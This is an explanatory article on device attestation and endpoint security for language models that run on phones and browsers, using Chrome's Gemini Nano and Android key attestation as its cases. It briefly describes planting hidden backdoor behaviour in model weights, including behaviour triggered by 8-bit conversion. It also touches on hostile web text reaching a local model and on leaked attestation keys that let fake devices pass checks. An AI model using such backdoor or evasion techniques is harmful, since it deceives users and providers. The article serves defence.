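# Device attestation and endpoint security for language models that run on users' devices

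## What the provider and the user each need to know

Device attestation is a set of techniques for proving to a remote party what a phone or computer is and what software it runs. Endpoint security is the broader work of protecting these devices, called endpoints because they sit at the ends of a network, against tampering and malicious software. Both are older than language models. A bank's server, for instance, may refuse to serve another machine until that machine has shown that it is in a known good state.

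Device attestation and endpoint security matter for language models because companies now ship some models to users' devices. A model on the user's own phone works offline and can handle private text without sending it anywhere. But the provider and the user have to rely on each other without ever meeting. The provider, the organisation that decides whether to send its model to the device, loses physical control of something that may have cost a great deal to train. The user, who holds and controls the device, receives a very large file that almost nobody can read.

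### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser illustrates both problems. On many desktop computers, Chrome keeps a file called weights.bin, about 4 GB in size, in an ordinary folder inside the user's profile. The file holds the weights of Gemini Nano, a small language model that Google built to run on phones and computers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they make up almost all of a model file. Chrome uses this model for writing help, scam detection and a few other features.

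In May 2026 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer, reported in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome had downloaded the model without asking. He had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for an automated audit of websites, and nobody ever typed or clicked in it. The next day the Mac's log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit, recorded Chrome creating the model's folder and, 14 minutes and 28 seconds later, moving the finished weights into place. An Engadget reporter then found the same file on another Mac, according to *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. Nobody outside Google knows how many computers have it. Sims reports in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that two Windows 11 machines a few years old were both ineligible for it.

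Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), published half a year before Hanff's post, differs in part from Hanff's account and describes a download on demand. When a web page first calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions, Chrome tests the graphics processor and then downloads a larger version of the model, a smaller one or none. Google notes an exception for fresh profiles with scam detection active, where just checking whether the model is available can start the download. The file Hanff found arrived without any person requesting it. Hanff's profile was a day old, so the exception may apply, though Hanff also found a Chrome feature flag for background model downloads switched on.

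The accounts also differ on deletion because they describe different events. Google writes that when Chrome itself removes the model, for example because the disk is filling up, it does not download the file again until an application requests it. Hanff relies on reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again after they deleted it by hand.

The user's position has improved somewhat since then, though a user still has to know about the model to refuse it. In a statement to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google said that in February it had begun adding a switch to Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. The journalist could not find the switch on a Mac. Google then rewrote its help page around the end of July. According to Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation* (2026),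 the new text explains that Chrome checks for adequate hardware, an unmetered connection and about 20 GB of free space before it downloads anything. It also explains that the settings switch is the only supported control, and that deleting the file by hand does not remove it for good. Google told Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026) that the installed model takes up about 4 GB. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Akár 4 GB tárhelyet is visszakaphatsz ezzel a Chrome-trükkel* (2026) was still advising readers to turn the feature off before deleting the file.

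Software can ask users before it downloads or runs a local model. Opera added local models to its desktop browser in October 2026, and according to Mediasat's *Opera adds WebAI, letting websites run AI models locally* (2026), the browser downloads nothing until the user turns the feature on. Each website must then ask for permission, much as it would for the webcam.

Users lack information as well as consent. Chrome replaces the whole model when a new version comes out, and in a September 2025 forum exchange, the Google engineer Thomas Steiner told a developer that users will not know when this has happened (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). A diagnostics page in the browser shows the version to users who know where to look. The text beside the settings switch used to say that the model worked "without sending your data to Google servers", but That Privacy Guy later reported that Google had removed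 those words. The deletion does not prove that Chrome sends any data, but it does show that ordinary users' only evidence about where their text goes was a sentence that Google could edit.

Google has put a model on disks it does not control, where a user can copy, delete or overwrite the file. On Android, by contrast, a system service called AICore holds the model, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. Android isolates that service from most other packages and blocks its direct internet access. Downloads pass through a separate companion app whose source code is public.

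### Hashes, signatures and what lies underneath them

In Hanff's logs, a 7 MB control file that points Chrome to the weights reached the computer over plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. Anyone on the network path could have altered the file, but Chrome catches such changes by checking a digital signature inside the package. Nearly every other check on a device also relies on digital signatures.

Device attestation starts with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one word or an entire model. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half of the output bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so 32 bytes are enough to identify a file of several gigabytes. When a device hashes the code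 or data it has loaded, engineers call the result a measurement.

A hash is only useful to someone who knows what it should be, and a signature lets them check that. The provider holds a private key *sk* and publishes a matching public key *pk*. To sign a file *m*, the provider computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if a holder of *sk* signed exactly that hash. Altering one weight changes H(*m*), so the old signature fails verification, and an attacker without *sk* cannot make a new one.

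A valid signature proves who signed the bytes and that the bytes have not changed since, but not that the model behaves well or that anybody wanted it. The file that Hanff objected to came through Google's normal, code-signed release channel.

The checker also needs to know that *pk* really belongs to the provider, or to a particular phone. It usually relies on a certificate, a signed statement from another party that "this public key belongs to this party". The signer's key needs a certificate too, which creates a certificate chain. A phone's key might have a certificate signed with a factory's key, and the factory's key might have one signed with the manufacturer's main key. The checker verifies each signature in turn until it reaches a key it already holds. If a thief steals the factory's key, they can sign certificates for phones that don't exist, and every signature in the chain will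 still be correct.

The chain of checks ends at a root of trust, which is hardware or a key that everyone assumes is trustworthy and on which every other check rests. NIST, the United States standards institute, defines roots of trust as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions, and adds that they must be secure by design because the rest of the system trusts them inherently. NIST's overview page, *Roots of Trust*, explains the reason for using them, which is that a flaw in any component beneath a software protection can undo that protection.

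A device's trusted computing base is all of its security-relevant hardware, firmware and software, together with their configurations, according to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Calling a component "trusted" means that security depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. A smaller trusted computing base is better because fewer mistakes can break the device's security.

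For an ordinary phone app, the base is very large because it includes the main operating system. Phone makers shrink it with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the device whose memory and code the hardware shields from that operating system. The main operating system and its apps make up the ordinary environment, which many papers call the "rich" execution environment. An attacker who takes over the ordinary environment should still be unable to get a key stored inside the TEE. A provider can run a model entirely in the ordinary environment, entirely behind hardware isolation, or split between the two, and these options differ greatly in speed and protection.

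### A million phones

Suppose a provider wants to ship a proprietary model with 8 billion weights to one million phones. At 8 bits per weight, the file is about 8 GB, twice the size of Chrome's model file. Sending it to every phone moves 8 petabytes of data, and so does each update that replaces the whole file, as Chrome's updates do. The provider wants to keep the weights secret, because a competitor who had them would have the product. The users want an assistant that does what the provider promised and keeps their messages on the phone.

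Any of several parties may be hostile, but the user is the hardest for the provider to defend against. Users can attack their own phones offline for as long as they like, and can ruin a few in the process. If one in 100,000 users has the skill and the wish to extract the weights, a provider with a million users should expect ten extractions. The chance of none at all is about one in 22,000 if the users act independently. One extraction is enough for the provider to lose control of the weights, because every phone holds the same file and the provider cannot recall a copy.

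With malware on the phone, unlike theft, the user is a victim. The malware may steal the user's prompts and the model's replies, or replace the model with an altered one that recommends a fraudulent website. It harms only the people whose phones are infected, so an infection rate of one phone in 100,000 would affect ten people in a million. A check that catches most infections is therefore very useful, even though one that stops most thieves may barely help the provider.

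Even when the provider and the user are both honest, a reseller or anyone else who handles the phone between factory and buyer can change its software before the buyer first switches it on. The buyer then has no earlier, unmodified state of the phone to compare it with.

The provider may also be hostile or careless. It can collect text that it promised to leave on the device, swap in a different model without notice, or ship a model with undisclosed behaviour. The tools that protect the provider do little to prevent this, and some make it harder to detect, because a TEE that hides the weights from a thief also hides them from the phone's owner. How far the user can check the provider depends on what the provider publishes and who controls the root of trust, usually the phone's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is also the provider, the user has no independent party to rely on.

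### Input, model and execution

Researchers also classify attackers by which part of the system they can access. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that puts the research on mobile on-device AI security into one framework, distinguishes three types.

An input-level adversary controls the data that goes into the model but does not alter the model file or the phone's software. The attacker wants an input that looks harmless to produce a wrong answer, or a particular answer the attacker has chosen. Huang and colleagues consider this type less practical, since users normally control their own inputs. That seems right for an app that classifies the user's own photographs, but it applies less well to a language model. An assistant that summarises web pages reads text written by strangers, and web developers can send their own prompts to the local Gemini Nano through an interface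 that Google (2026) declared stable in Chrome 148. Attestation does not help here, because the model and the phone are genuine and only the text is bad.

A model-level adversary accesses the model file to steal or change it. Huang and colleagues rate this type as often more practical, because the provider ships the file to devices that attackers may own. Secrecy can fail even if no one steals the file. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers worked out which public model each app's developers had started from, built a close imitation and used it to fool 38 of 53 Android apps. The developers had wrongly assumed that attackers could not identify the origin of a customised model.

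Tampering can be just as hard to notice. Huang and colleagues also describe an attack that rewrote selected weights, enough to plant hidden behaviour, while the model still worked normally on ordinary inputs. A few test prompts would not have exposed the change, but a hash of the file would have. A hash can't reveal a problem that was already in the approved file, though. Other researchers have built models whose hidden behaviour appears only when conversion to 8 bits truncates the weights. The provider with a million phones would therefore have to test the 8-bit file that the phones load, because testing the full-precision original in the data centre would miss the problem.

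An execution-level adversary watches or interferes with the model while it runs. Encrypting the model file does not by itself protect the weights from this adversary, because the phone has to decrypt them into memory to compute with them. Huang and colleagues call this kind of attack practical on a phone that the attacker owns and has modified. Observing another person's phone during live use, or reaching inside hardware isolation, requires much stronger assumptions about the attacker.

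An attacker who has the model file may still be unable to use it. Some developers use their own encryption and their own software for running models, and the attacker may never reassemble the pieces. That is true of a typical attacker, but the provider of a valuable model has to worry about the most patient one.

Research has covered these dangers unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, which trick a model with crafted inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Theft concerns the provider more than the user, so a deployment built from published defences will protect the provider better.

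### Five measures

For the million phones, the provider can combine five kinds of check. Device authentication establishes which device is asking, usually by having it sign something with a key that its maker built in. Remote attestation also checks the device's state. In the terms of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an attester (the phone) produces signed evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. Here, the relying party is the provider's server, which decides whether to release the 8 GB. The same standard, edited by Birkholz (2023) and others, lists the protection of confidential machine-learning models among its reference uses.

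Model attestation checks the weights against the version that the provider or device maker approved. Control-flow integrity, enforced on the device, lets the program that runs the model jump only to places its design allows, so an attacker who finds a memory bug cannot easily redirect it. Malware detection searches the phone and the model file for hostile code.

| Measure | Question | For whom | What it leaves open |
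|---|---|---|---|
| Device authentication | Is this a genuine device, and the same one as before? | Mainly the provider | Which software it runs, and what its owner intends |
| Remote attestation | Which software did the device load, and in what environment? | Mainly the provider; also the user, if the user can see and check the evidence | Bugs in approved software, and changes in the interval between the check and the use that relies on it (the time-of-check gap) |
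| Model attestation | Are these the weights that the provider or device maker approved? | Both | Whether the approved model behaves well, and whether somebody has copied it |
| Control-flow integrity | Does the running program jump only where its design allows? | Both | Attacks that corrupt data without diverting the program, and hostile prompts |
| Malware detection | Does the phone or the model file contain recognisable hostile code? | Mainly the user; the provider when it decides whom to admit | New malware, and any malware that controls the system doing the scan |

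## Confirming which device is asking

Device authentication lets a server check that a request for the provider's 8 GB of weights comes from a genuine phone, and that a later request comes from the same phone. Without it, the server cannot distinguish a phone's request from an identical one sent by a program on a rented computer.

### Challenge, signature, certificate

Device authentication relies on a private key that the phone's secure hardware generates and never releases, so unlike a password, the key can't be copied and used from another machine. On Android, that hardware is either the trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor or StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip. Apps can use the key only by having the hardware sign data with it.

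For the provider's app on an Android phone, the exchange goes like this:

1. The server picks a nonce *n*, a random number it will use only once, and sends it to the phone.
2. The app passes *n* to the secure hardware and asks for a new key pair, *sk* and *pk*.
3. The hardware keeps *sk* and issues a certificate containing *pk*, *n* and a description of the key. It signs the certificate with another private key, the attestation key, which exists to certify other keys.
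4. The phone sends back this certificate and the chain that links the attestation key to Google's root key.
5. The server checks each signature in the chain, confirms that the root is one it already holds, compares *n* with the number it sent, and looks for the certificates on a public list of revoked keys.
6. On later visits, the server sends a new nonce *n′* and the phone returns *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*n′*)). The server runs Verify(*pk*, H(*n′*), *s*).

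The nonce stops an eavesdropper from replaying a valid answer recorded earlier. If nonces are 128 random bits, an old recording has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching a new challenge. The whole exchange takes a few kilobytes, which is negligible compared with the size of the model.

Developers make mistakes at step 5. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns them to run the checks on a separate server, because a compromised phone could approve itself. The server should also trust only the key description nearest the root, which secure hardware wrote, because an attacker may have added certificates with false descriptions further down the chain. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 produce certificates in the same format but sign them with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone can forge them.

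Few app developers use attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of how Android apps store keys, found 2,724 requests for an attestation certificate, covering 0.98% of keys. An earlier scan of 112,886 apps, in January 2021, found five apps that used it.

Apple's equivalent works similarly. According to *I-HITL* (2026), an iPhone app can create a key in the Secure Enclave, a dedicated hardware component that never exports it. Apple's App Attest service then certifies that the hardware holds the key and identifies the app that created it.

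### What a valid answer proves

According to Android Developers, if the chain ends at Google's root and none of its certificates are on the revocation list, the key has the properties listed in the certificate and is in hardware that Google believes to be secure. Later signatures with the same key show that the same chip is answering.

None of this depends on what software the phone is running. An owner who replaces the operating system still has the same genuine chip, and it will still sign a nonce. (The certificate can also carry a record of the software state, which the next section covers.)

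A valid signature does not prove that the phone's owner wanted to sign, either. Malware cannot copy the key, but may be able to use it while controlling the phone. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a white paper on digital identity cards, acknowledges that malware on the phone can enable impersonation that a remote party has almost no way to detect. Android developers can reduce the risk by requiring a PIN or fingerprint before the hardware uses a key. *I-HITL* notes that keys certified through App Attest do not support this kind of condition.

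A thief's computer can also request the model and forward the provider's challenge to a genuine phone, which signs it. To keep that computer from using the download, the provider has to encrypt the weights so that only the phone that signed the challenge can decrypt them.

### How the phone gets its attestation key

A phone can get a certified attestation key in several ways.

The simplest approach is for the manufacturer to give each device its own key. Many PCs, for example, contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a unique key pair called the endorsement key, which the manufacturer can certify. If a thief extracts the key, only one machine is affected. But if the machine identifies itself to every service with the same unique key, services can use that key to track it. The TPM's designers therefore had the chip generate a second key for everyday use. A trusted third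 party, called the privacy certificate authority, checks the endorsement key and certifies the second key, which is the only one that services see.

Android started with batch keys instead. Manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a key supplied by Google on each device, and every phone in a batch received the same one (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). A service therefore cannot use the key to tell phones in the same batch apart.

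The weakness is that a secret has to travel from Google to the manufacturer and then onto the production line. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for checking attestations, explains how these keys leak. Normally the phone stores its batch key in a file encrypted for its own hardware, so a copy is useless on any other phone. But manufacturers' test tools can also import unencrypted keys, and some manufacturers or suppliers have let such keys reach phones on sale. Anyone who extracts one of these files can load the key onto another device. Google forbids shipping phones with unencrypted keys, but fully automated checks are impractical, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. A-SIT Plus also argues against assuming that every factory key can leak, since many older phones store theirs properly.

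Google's replacement is remote key provisioning, which Bires (2022) announced in *Upgrading Android Attestation* as a way to prevent leaks from the supply chain and let phones recover after a security flaw. The secure hardware in each phone creates its own device key pair, and only the public key leaves that hardware. The manufacturer collects the public keys in the factory and uploads them to Google. It can also certify them with its own key, but it must first pass an audit of its factory's physical security, key storage and incident response plans, according to the Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's code and specifications.

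When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the hardware generates a pool of new attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with the device key. Google's server checks that signature against the manufacturer's records and returns short-lived certificates. Android then gives each app its own attestation key from the pool. Bires expected certificates to last up to two months, but Google now says they rotate every 14 days.

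Google's server does roughly the same job as the TPM's privacy certificate authority, but it does not have to be online whenever an app needs a certificate, because phones collect certificates in advance.

An attacker who breaks into the factory's records now finds only public keys. Breaking into a single phone's hardware may still give an attacker a working identity, but Google can stop issuing certificates to that phone, and its existing certificates soon expire. Google's certificates also include the approximate number issued to the phone in the past 30 days. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* suggests treating a number that is orders of magnitude above average as a sign of abuse, such as one phone supplying identities to many fake phones.

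### What changed in 2026

Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning, according to Android Developers. Google's specification lists support as mandatory from Android 13, but its developer guide describes it as still optional in Android 15. A provider therefore can't tell from the Android version alone how an older phone got its key.

Since this spring, the root certificate has made it easier to identify Android phones with factory keys. In February 2026 Google began issuing certificates under a new root key, which uses elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA P-384) instead of RSA. Phones with remote provisioning were to use only the new root by 10 April. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that the switch happened and warns that any server without the new root now rejects most modern Android phones. Phones with factory keys will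 stay on the old root because they cannot change over, so servers need to accept both. A provider can apply stricter rules to phones whose certificate chains still end at the old root.

The move to remote provisioning was a response to leaked factory keys, but Google says only that the new root is meant to improve security and reliability. Google also plans to add a root key that uses a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

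### One leaked key, 100,000 phones

Older phones will keep their batch keys for as long as people use the phones. The batch size comes from Android's compatibility rules. For Android 8, the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* required manufacturers to share each attestation key among enough phones that the key could not identify any one of them. One way to comply was to use the same key for at least 100,000 units of a model. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* shows that a September 2024 revision deleted that figure, and the project's rules for Android 17 require only that attestation keys not work as permanent device identifiers.

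Suppose all one million of the provider's phones are older models, in ten batches of 100,000, and one batch key leaks. A thief can set up any number of fake phones with valid certificates. If the provider keeps accepting the leaked key, it may send the model to anyone who buys a copy, since the attestation key looks the same on a fake phone as on the 100,000 real ones. If the provider rejects the key, it locks out a tenth of its users, though nothing is wrong with their phones.

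Sharing keys also makes a leak more likely when thieves extract keys from phones. Suppose one phone in 100,000 gives up its key. If every phone had its own key, the provider would expect to revoke ten keys and lock out ten phones. With batch keys, one bad phone compromises its entire batch, and the chance that a batch contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

Revocation would then lock out about 632,000 of the million phones on average. This assumes that phones fail independently. Real leaks probably cluster, because a manufacturer that mishandles one key is likely to mishandle others, so the same number of bad phones would be spread across fewer batches.

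Google publishes the revocation list that servers check. Barnes and Willden describe its two statuses, "revoked" (permanent) and "suspended" (temporary). Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, watching social media and taking reports from researchers. According to Android Developers, Google typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, but it considers how many phones this would affect and usually waits if those phones can securely get new keys.

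A leaked key therefore works for a while, and a thief who uses it sparingly may go unnoticed for longer. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys traded online often last from a few days to a couple of weeks. It considers leaked keys a poor tool for mass malware campaigns, which have cheaper options such as phishing. It thinks they matter most to services that use attestation to decide whom to admit, as the provider's model server does.

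Google's Play Integrity service gives apps a ready-made verdict on a device. According to Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, Google changes a device's verdict when it has evidence of key compromise, and it can issue temporary verdicts based on other signals when hardware signals are unavailable. Temporary verdicts let more people keep access, but they rest on weaker evidence about the device.

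### Remembering a key instead of trusting a root

After the first visit, the provider no longer has to rely on Google's root. It can pin the phone's public key *pk*, which means storing the key and accepting only signatures that match it for that user. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, argues that pinning gives much stronger security because it depends on one device's hardware and not on every manufacturer's handling of keys. GrapheneOS has a stake in how apps check phones, since some apps refuse to run on its system. But its argument holds, because a batch key stolen from another phone does not help a thief sign with the pinned key.

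Pinning can't confirm that a device is genuine on its first visit, however. A program on a rented computer can also generate a key pair, and a server that pins it will keep recognising the impostor. A factory reset also erases the phone's keys, so the server treats an existing user's phone as new.

The provider can use Google's root for the first visit and pinning afterwards, which also reduces the batch problem. Phones that enrolled before a key leaked still have their own pinned keys, so the provider could keep serving them and turn away only new phones that present the leaked key. To do this, it needs to know roughly when the leak happened. An entry in Google's list can include a reason and the certificate's expiry date, but it has no field for the date of the leak.

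### Recognising a phone without tracking it

A pinned key lets the provider link all of a phone's visits, which users would probably expect from an app they installed. The greater danger is that several services could compare records, recognize the same phone, and combine what they know about its owner.

Batch keys prevent this because each phone shares its key with 100,000 others. Remote provisioning gives each app its own attestation key, so keys from two apps do not match. Google acknowledges that services can still link keys created in the same app within the same 14-day period.

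Android also offers an identifier that expires, which the Android Open Source Project defines as the first 128 bits of HMAC(*T* ‖ *C* ‖ *R*, *HBK*). HMAC is a hash that only someone with a secret key can compute, and ‖ joins values end to end. *T* is a counter that changes every 30 days, *C* identifies the app, *R* marks a recent reset, and *HBK* is a secret that never leaves the TEE. A different app or a new 30-day period gives an unrelated number.

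Some phones can also certify their serial number and IMEI, the number that identifies a handset to mobile networks. An employer checking its own phones may need these identifiers, but a provider shipping a model to the public does not.

The group behind the TPM standard adopted Direct Anonymous Attestation so that a chip could prove it was genuine without revealing which chip it was, and without a third party certifying each new key. The chip joins the scheme once, when an issuer such as the manufacturer checks that it is genuine and signs its secret number *f* without seeing it. The chip can then prove to any service that it knows *f* and has a valid issuer's signature on it, without revealing either.

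This requires a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As a simpler example, suppose a chip knows *x*, and everyone knows *g* and *y* = *g*ˣ, in a mathematical group where computing *x* from *y* is infeasible.

1. The chip picks a random *r* and sends *t* = *g*ʳ.
2. The service sends a random challenge *c*.
3. The chip replies with *z* = *r* + *cx*.
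4. The service checks that *g*ᶻ = *t* · *y*ᶜ.

The check works because *g* to the power *r* + *cx* is *g*ʳ multiplied by (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. Anyone who could answer two different challenges *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the same *t* could compute *x* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*c*₁ − *c*₂), so someone who does not know *x* can prepare for at most one challenge and will almost certainly get a different one. The service learns nothing about *x*, because it could have produced a convincing record itself by choosing *c* and *z* first and then calculating the *t* that fits.

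In Direct Anonymous Attestation, even *y* would identify the chip, because it never changes. The chip therefore scrambles its credential afresh each time and proves a longer statement about the scrambled version. The service needs only the issuer's public key to check the proof.

To recognise returning devices, a service can also ask the chip for *K* = *B*ᶠ, with *B* calculated from the service's name. The same chip always gives that service the same *K*, but two services use different values of *B*, so they cannot match their records. If a thief publishes *f*, the service can compute *B*ᶠ and reject that chip without affecting the rest of the group. A thief who keeps *f* private is harder to catch, though thousands of requests with the same *K* would look suspicious.

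These schemes are hard to get right. Cryptographers published the first in 2004 and later had to repair it, and at least one of its successors was also insecure. Working versions have still reached PCs. Intel built a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, into its SGX processors. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a verifier checks the public key of a group of processors instead of an individual processor's key.

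Android relies on rotating certificates, so its users have to trust Google's provisioning server not to link their keys. Google says the server keeps no lasting record of what it signs. In its white paper, Google also suggests that phones could one day prove in zero knowledge that they have a valid certificate chain, but says this would need substantial research first.

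## Verifying the software on the device

Device authentication shows that a request comes from a genuine phone, but not whether that phone runs the manufacturer's software or a system modified to copy weights out of memory. With remote attestation, the phone's secure hardware signs a record of the software the phone started, and a remote party compares that record with the values it expects.

### Recording what the phone starts

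A phone or PC starts in stages. In an example from the IETF, code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under measured boot, each stage measures the next by hashing it before handing over control, and the kernel can also measure an app. No stage measures itself, because a malicious bootloader would record the hash of an honest one. Nothing runs before the read-only code to measure it, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it, and it becomes part of the root of trust.

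The measurements also need protection from later stages. PCs usually keep them in the TPM, in registers that ordinary software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend a register with a new measurement *m*, which changes its value from *R* to

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*).

A register that starts at 0 and receives three measurements ends up at H(H(H(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃). If someone has altered the bootloader, the read-only code adds the wrong hash before the altered bootloader runs. To restore the register's expected value, the bootloader would need an input that hashes to exactly that value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. But the chip does not examine the software itself. The IETF notes that a TPM depends on other components to feed it values, so it will sign false hashes if the first code to run supplies them.

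Android's verified boot checks signatures as the phone starts. According to A-SIT Plus, signed metadata on the phone identifies the key that authorises the system images and includes version counters. The bootloader compares these counters with copies in tamper-resistant storage and rejects an older image even if its signature is valid. Not every phone advertises this protection. Once Android is running, a kernel feature called dm-verity keeps checking the system partitions. The secure hardware receives the result of verified boot from the bootloader and includes it in the certificates it issues.

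### One attestation from start to finish

The IETF architecture defines four more roles besides the attester, verifier and relying party. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign honestly. A reference value provider, often also the manufacturer, supplies the known-good values. A verifier owner and a relying party owner set the policies that the verifier and the relying party apply. When one of the million phones asks for the model, the exchange goes like this:

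1. The phone starts, and its boot stages record their measurements or the result of verified boot.
2. The provider's app asks for the model, and the verifier sends a nonce *n*.
3. The app passes *n* to the secure hardware, which assembles the evidence *E* from *n* and the recorded state. It computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*E*)) with its attestation key.
4. The app sends *E*, *s* and the certificate chain to the verifier.
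5. The verifier checks the signature and the chain up to a root it trusts, and looks for the certificates on the revocation list.
6. It compares *n* with the number it sent, and the recorded state with the reference values.
7. It issues an attestation result, which can be a plain pass or fail or a more detailed description.
8. The relying party applies its own policy to the result and sends the model or withholds it.

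Steps 7 and 8 are separate because one verifier can serve many relying parties with different needs. A phone last patched eight months ago may be good enough for a game but not for a proprietary model.

The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier chose *n*. The measurements can be much older. A phone that last restarted 40 days ago will sign 40-day-old measurements together with a fresh nonce.

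The IETF describes two alternatives to nonces. One is a signed timestamp, which requires a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs lack one. The other is an identifier that a central service sends to everyone at intervals, so the verifier does not have to store a nonce for every device. The provider has little need for that, since a million 16-byte nonces take up 16 MB.

The phone's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the phone sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the phone gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer.

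A phone can show the same passport to several services, but the result becomes out of date, and the phone cannot get a new one while the verifier is offline. A background check gives the relying party an up-to-date answer, but also gives it the evidence. This affects privacy and security, since an attacker who knows that a phone runs outdated firmware knows which flaws to try. The provider can also run the verifier and the relying party on one server, so they do not need to exchange messages.

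### The evidence from one phone

On Android, the evidence is the certificate that the secure hardware issues for a new key. The table shows part of a certificate that the provider's server might receive on 5 December 2026. The values are invented, but the fields come from the Android Open Source Project's specification.

| Field | Value | Provider's rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | TrustedEnvironment | TEE or StrongBox | Accept |
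| Challenge | *n* | Same number the server sent | Accept |
| Bootloader locked | True | Must be true | Accept |
| Verified boot state | Verified | Verified, or SelfSigned with a key on the provider's list | Accept |
| Operating system patch level | 202610 | At most 12 months old | Accept |
| Vendor patch level | 20251105 | At most 12 months old | Refuse |
| App name and version | com.example.assistant, 42 | Correct name, version 40 or later | Accept |
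| Digest of the app's signing certificate | 5b1e… | Same as the provider's certificate | Accept |

This phone fails on one field. Its maker has kept Android itself up to date, but the vendor software, which includes hardware drivers, last received a security patch 13 months ago. An attacker could use a known driver flaw to take over the operating system, so the provider withholds the model, even though the user has done nothing wrong and may have no update to install.

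The verified boot state has four possible values. "Verified" means an unbroken chain of signatures leads back to the key the manufacturer built in. "SelfSigned" means the chain is also unbroken but leads back to a key the user installed. "Unverified" means the bootloader is unlocked, so anyone with the phone could have changed the software. "Failed" means verification failed, and the other boot fields carry no guarantee.

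A provider that accepts only the Verified state will turn away users of alternative systems such as GrapheneOS, which boot in the SelfSigned state. GrapheneOS publishes the hashes of its boot keys for each supported phone, and leaves out phones that no longer receive proper security updates. A server can compare the certificate's boot key with that list and accept GrapheneOS without accepting every self-signed system.

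The app fields are weaker evidence than the boot fields. The Android Open Source Project describes the app's identity as the Android platform's belief about which apps may use the key. An attacker who takes over Android while it is running could therefore give a false app name, and the hardware would sign it. By contrast, GrapheneOS says that even an attacker with full control of the running system cannot easily falsify the patch level that the hardware signs. The provider should trust the app's identity only as much as it trusts the operating system.

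All of these fields describe the phone when it generated the key, and later signatures with that key do not update them. A provider that wants newer evidence has to ask for a new key.

### Play Integrity

A provider can check Android certificates on its own server or use Google's Play Integrity. With Play Integrity, the phone sends its evidence to Google's servers, which return a signed and encrypted token that the app passes to the provider. This is the passport model, and the provider sees Google's verdict instead of the certificate.

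Google changed the meaning of the device verdicts in May 2025. Android Developers lists the new requirements for phones with Android 13 or later and the estimated effect of each change.

| Verdict | Requirement | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | A physical Android device with key attestation; the bootloader may be unlocked | About 0.4% fewer |
| Device integrity | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system | About 0.4% affected |
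| Strong integrity | Device integrity, plus security updates to all partitions in the past year | About 14.5% fewer |

The strong verdict is the natural choice for a provider that wants to protect its weights, because it excludes phones with long-known flaws, but it also excludes many honest users. If all million phones had met the old standard, a drop of 14.5% would have cut off 145,000. The basic verdict is of little use for deciding whether to release a model to a device, because Google says it cannot guarantee that such a device is not acting as a proxy, for example for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere.

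Germany's interior ministry, BMI, has guidelines for a digital identity wallet that require the strong verdict on Android 13 and later but accept device integrity on Android 9 to 12. The server must also confirm that Google recognises the app, that the signing certificate is correct and that the app is recent enough. The guidelines add that direct key attestation could support systems without Google Play.

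Before reading any verdict, the server has to confirm that the token belongs to its own request. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, it should compare the nonce or request hash in the token with the original. Google warns that someone could spoof the package name in the same part of the token.

Google allows 10,000 requests a day by default, so checking a million phones once would take 100 days. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit.

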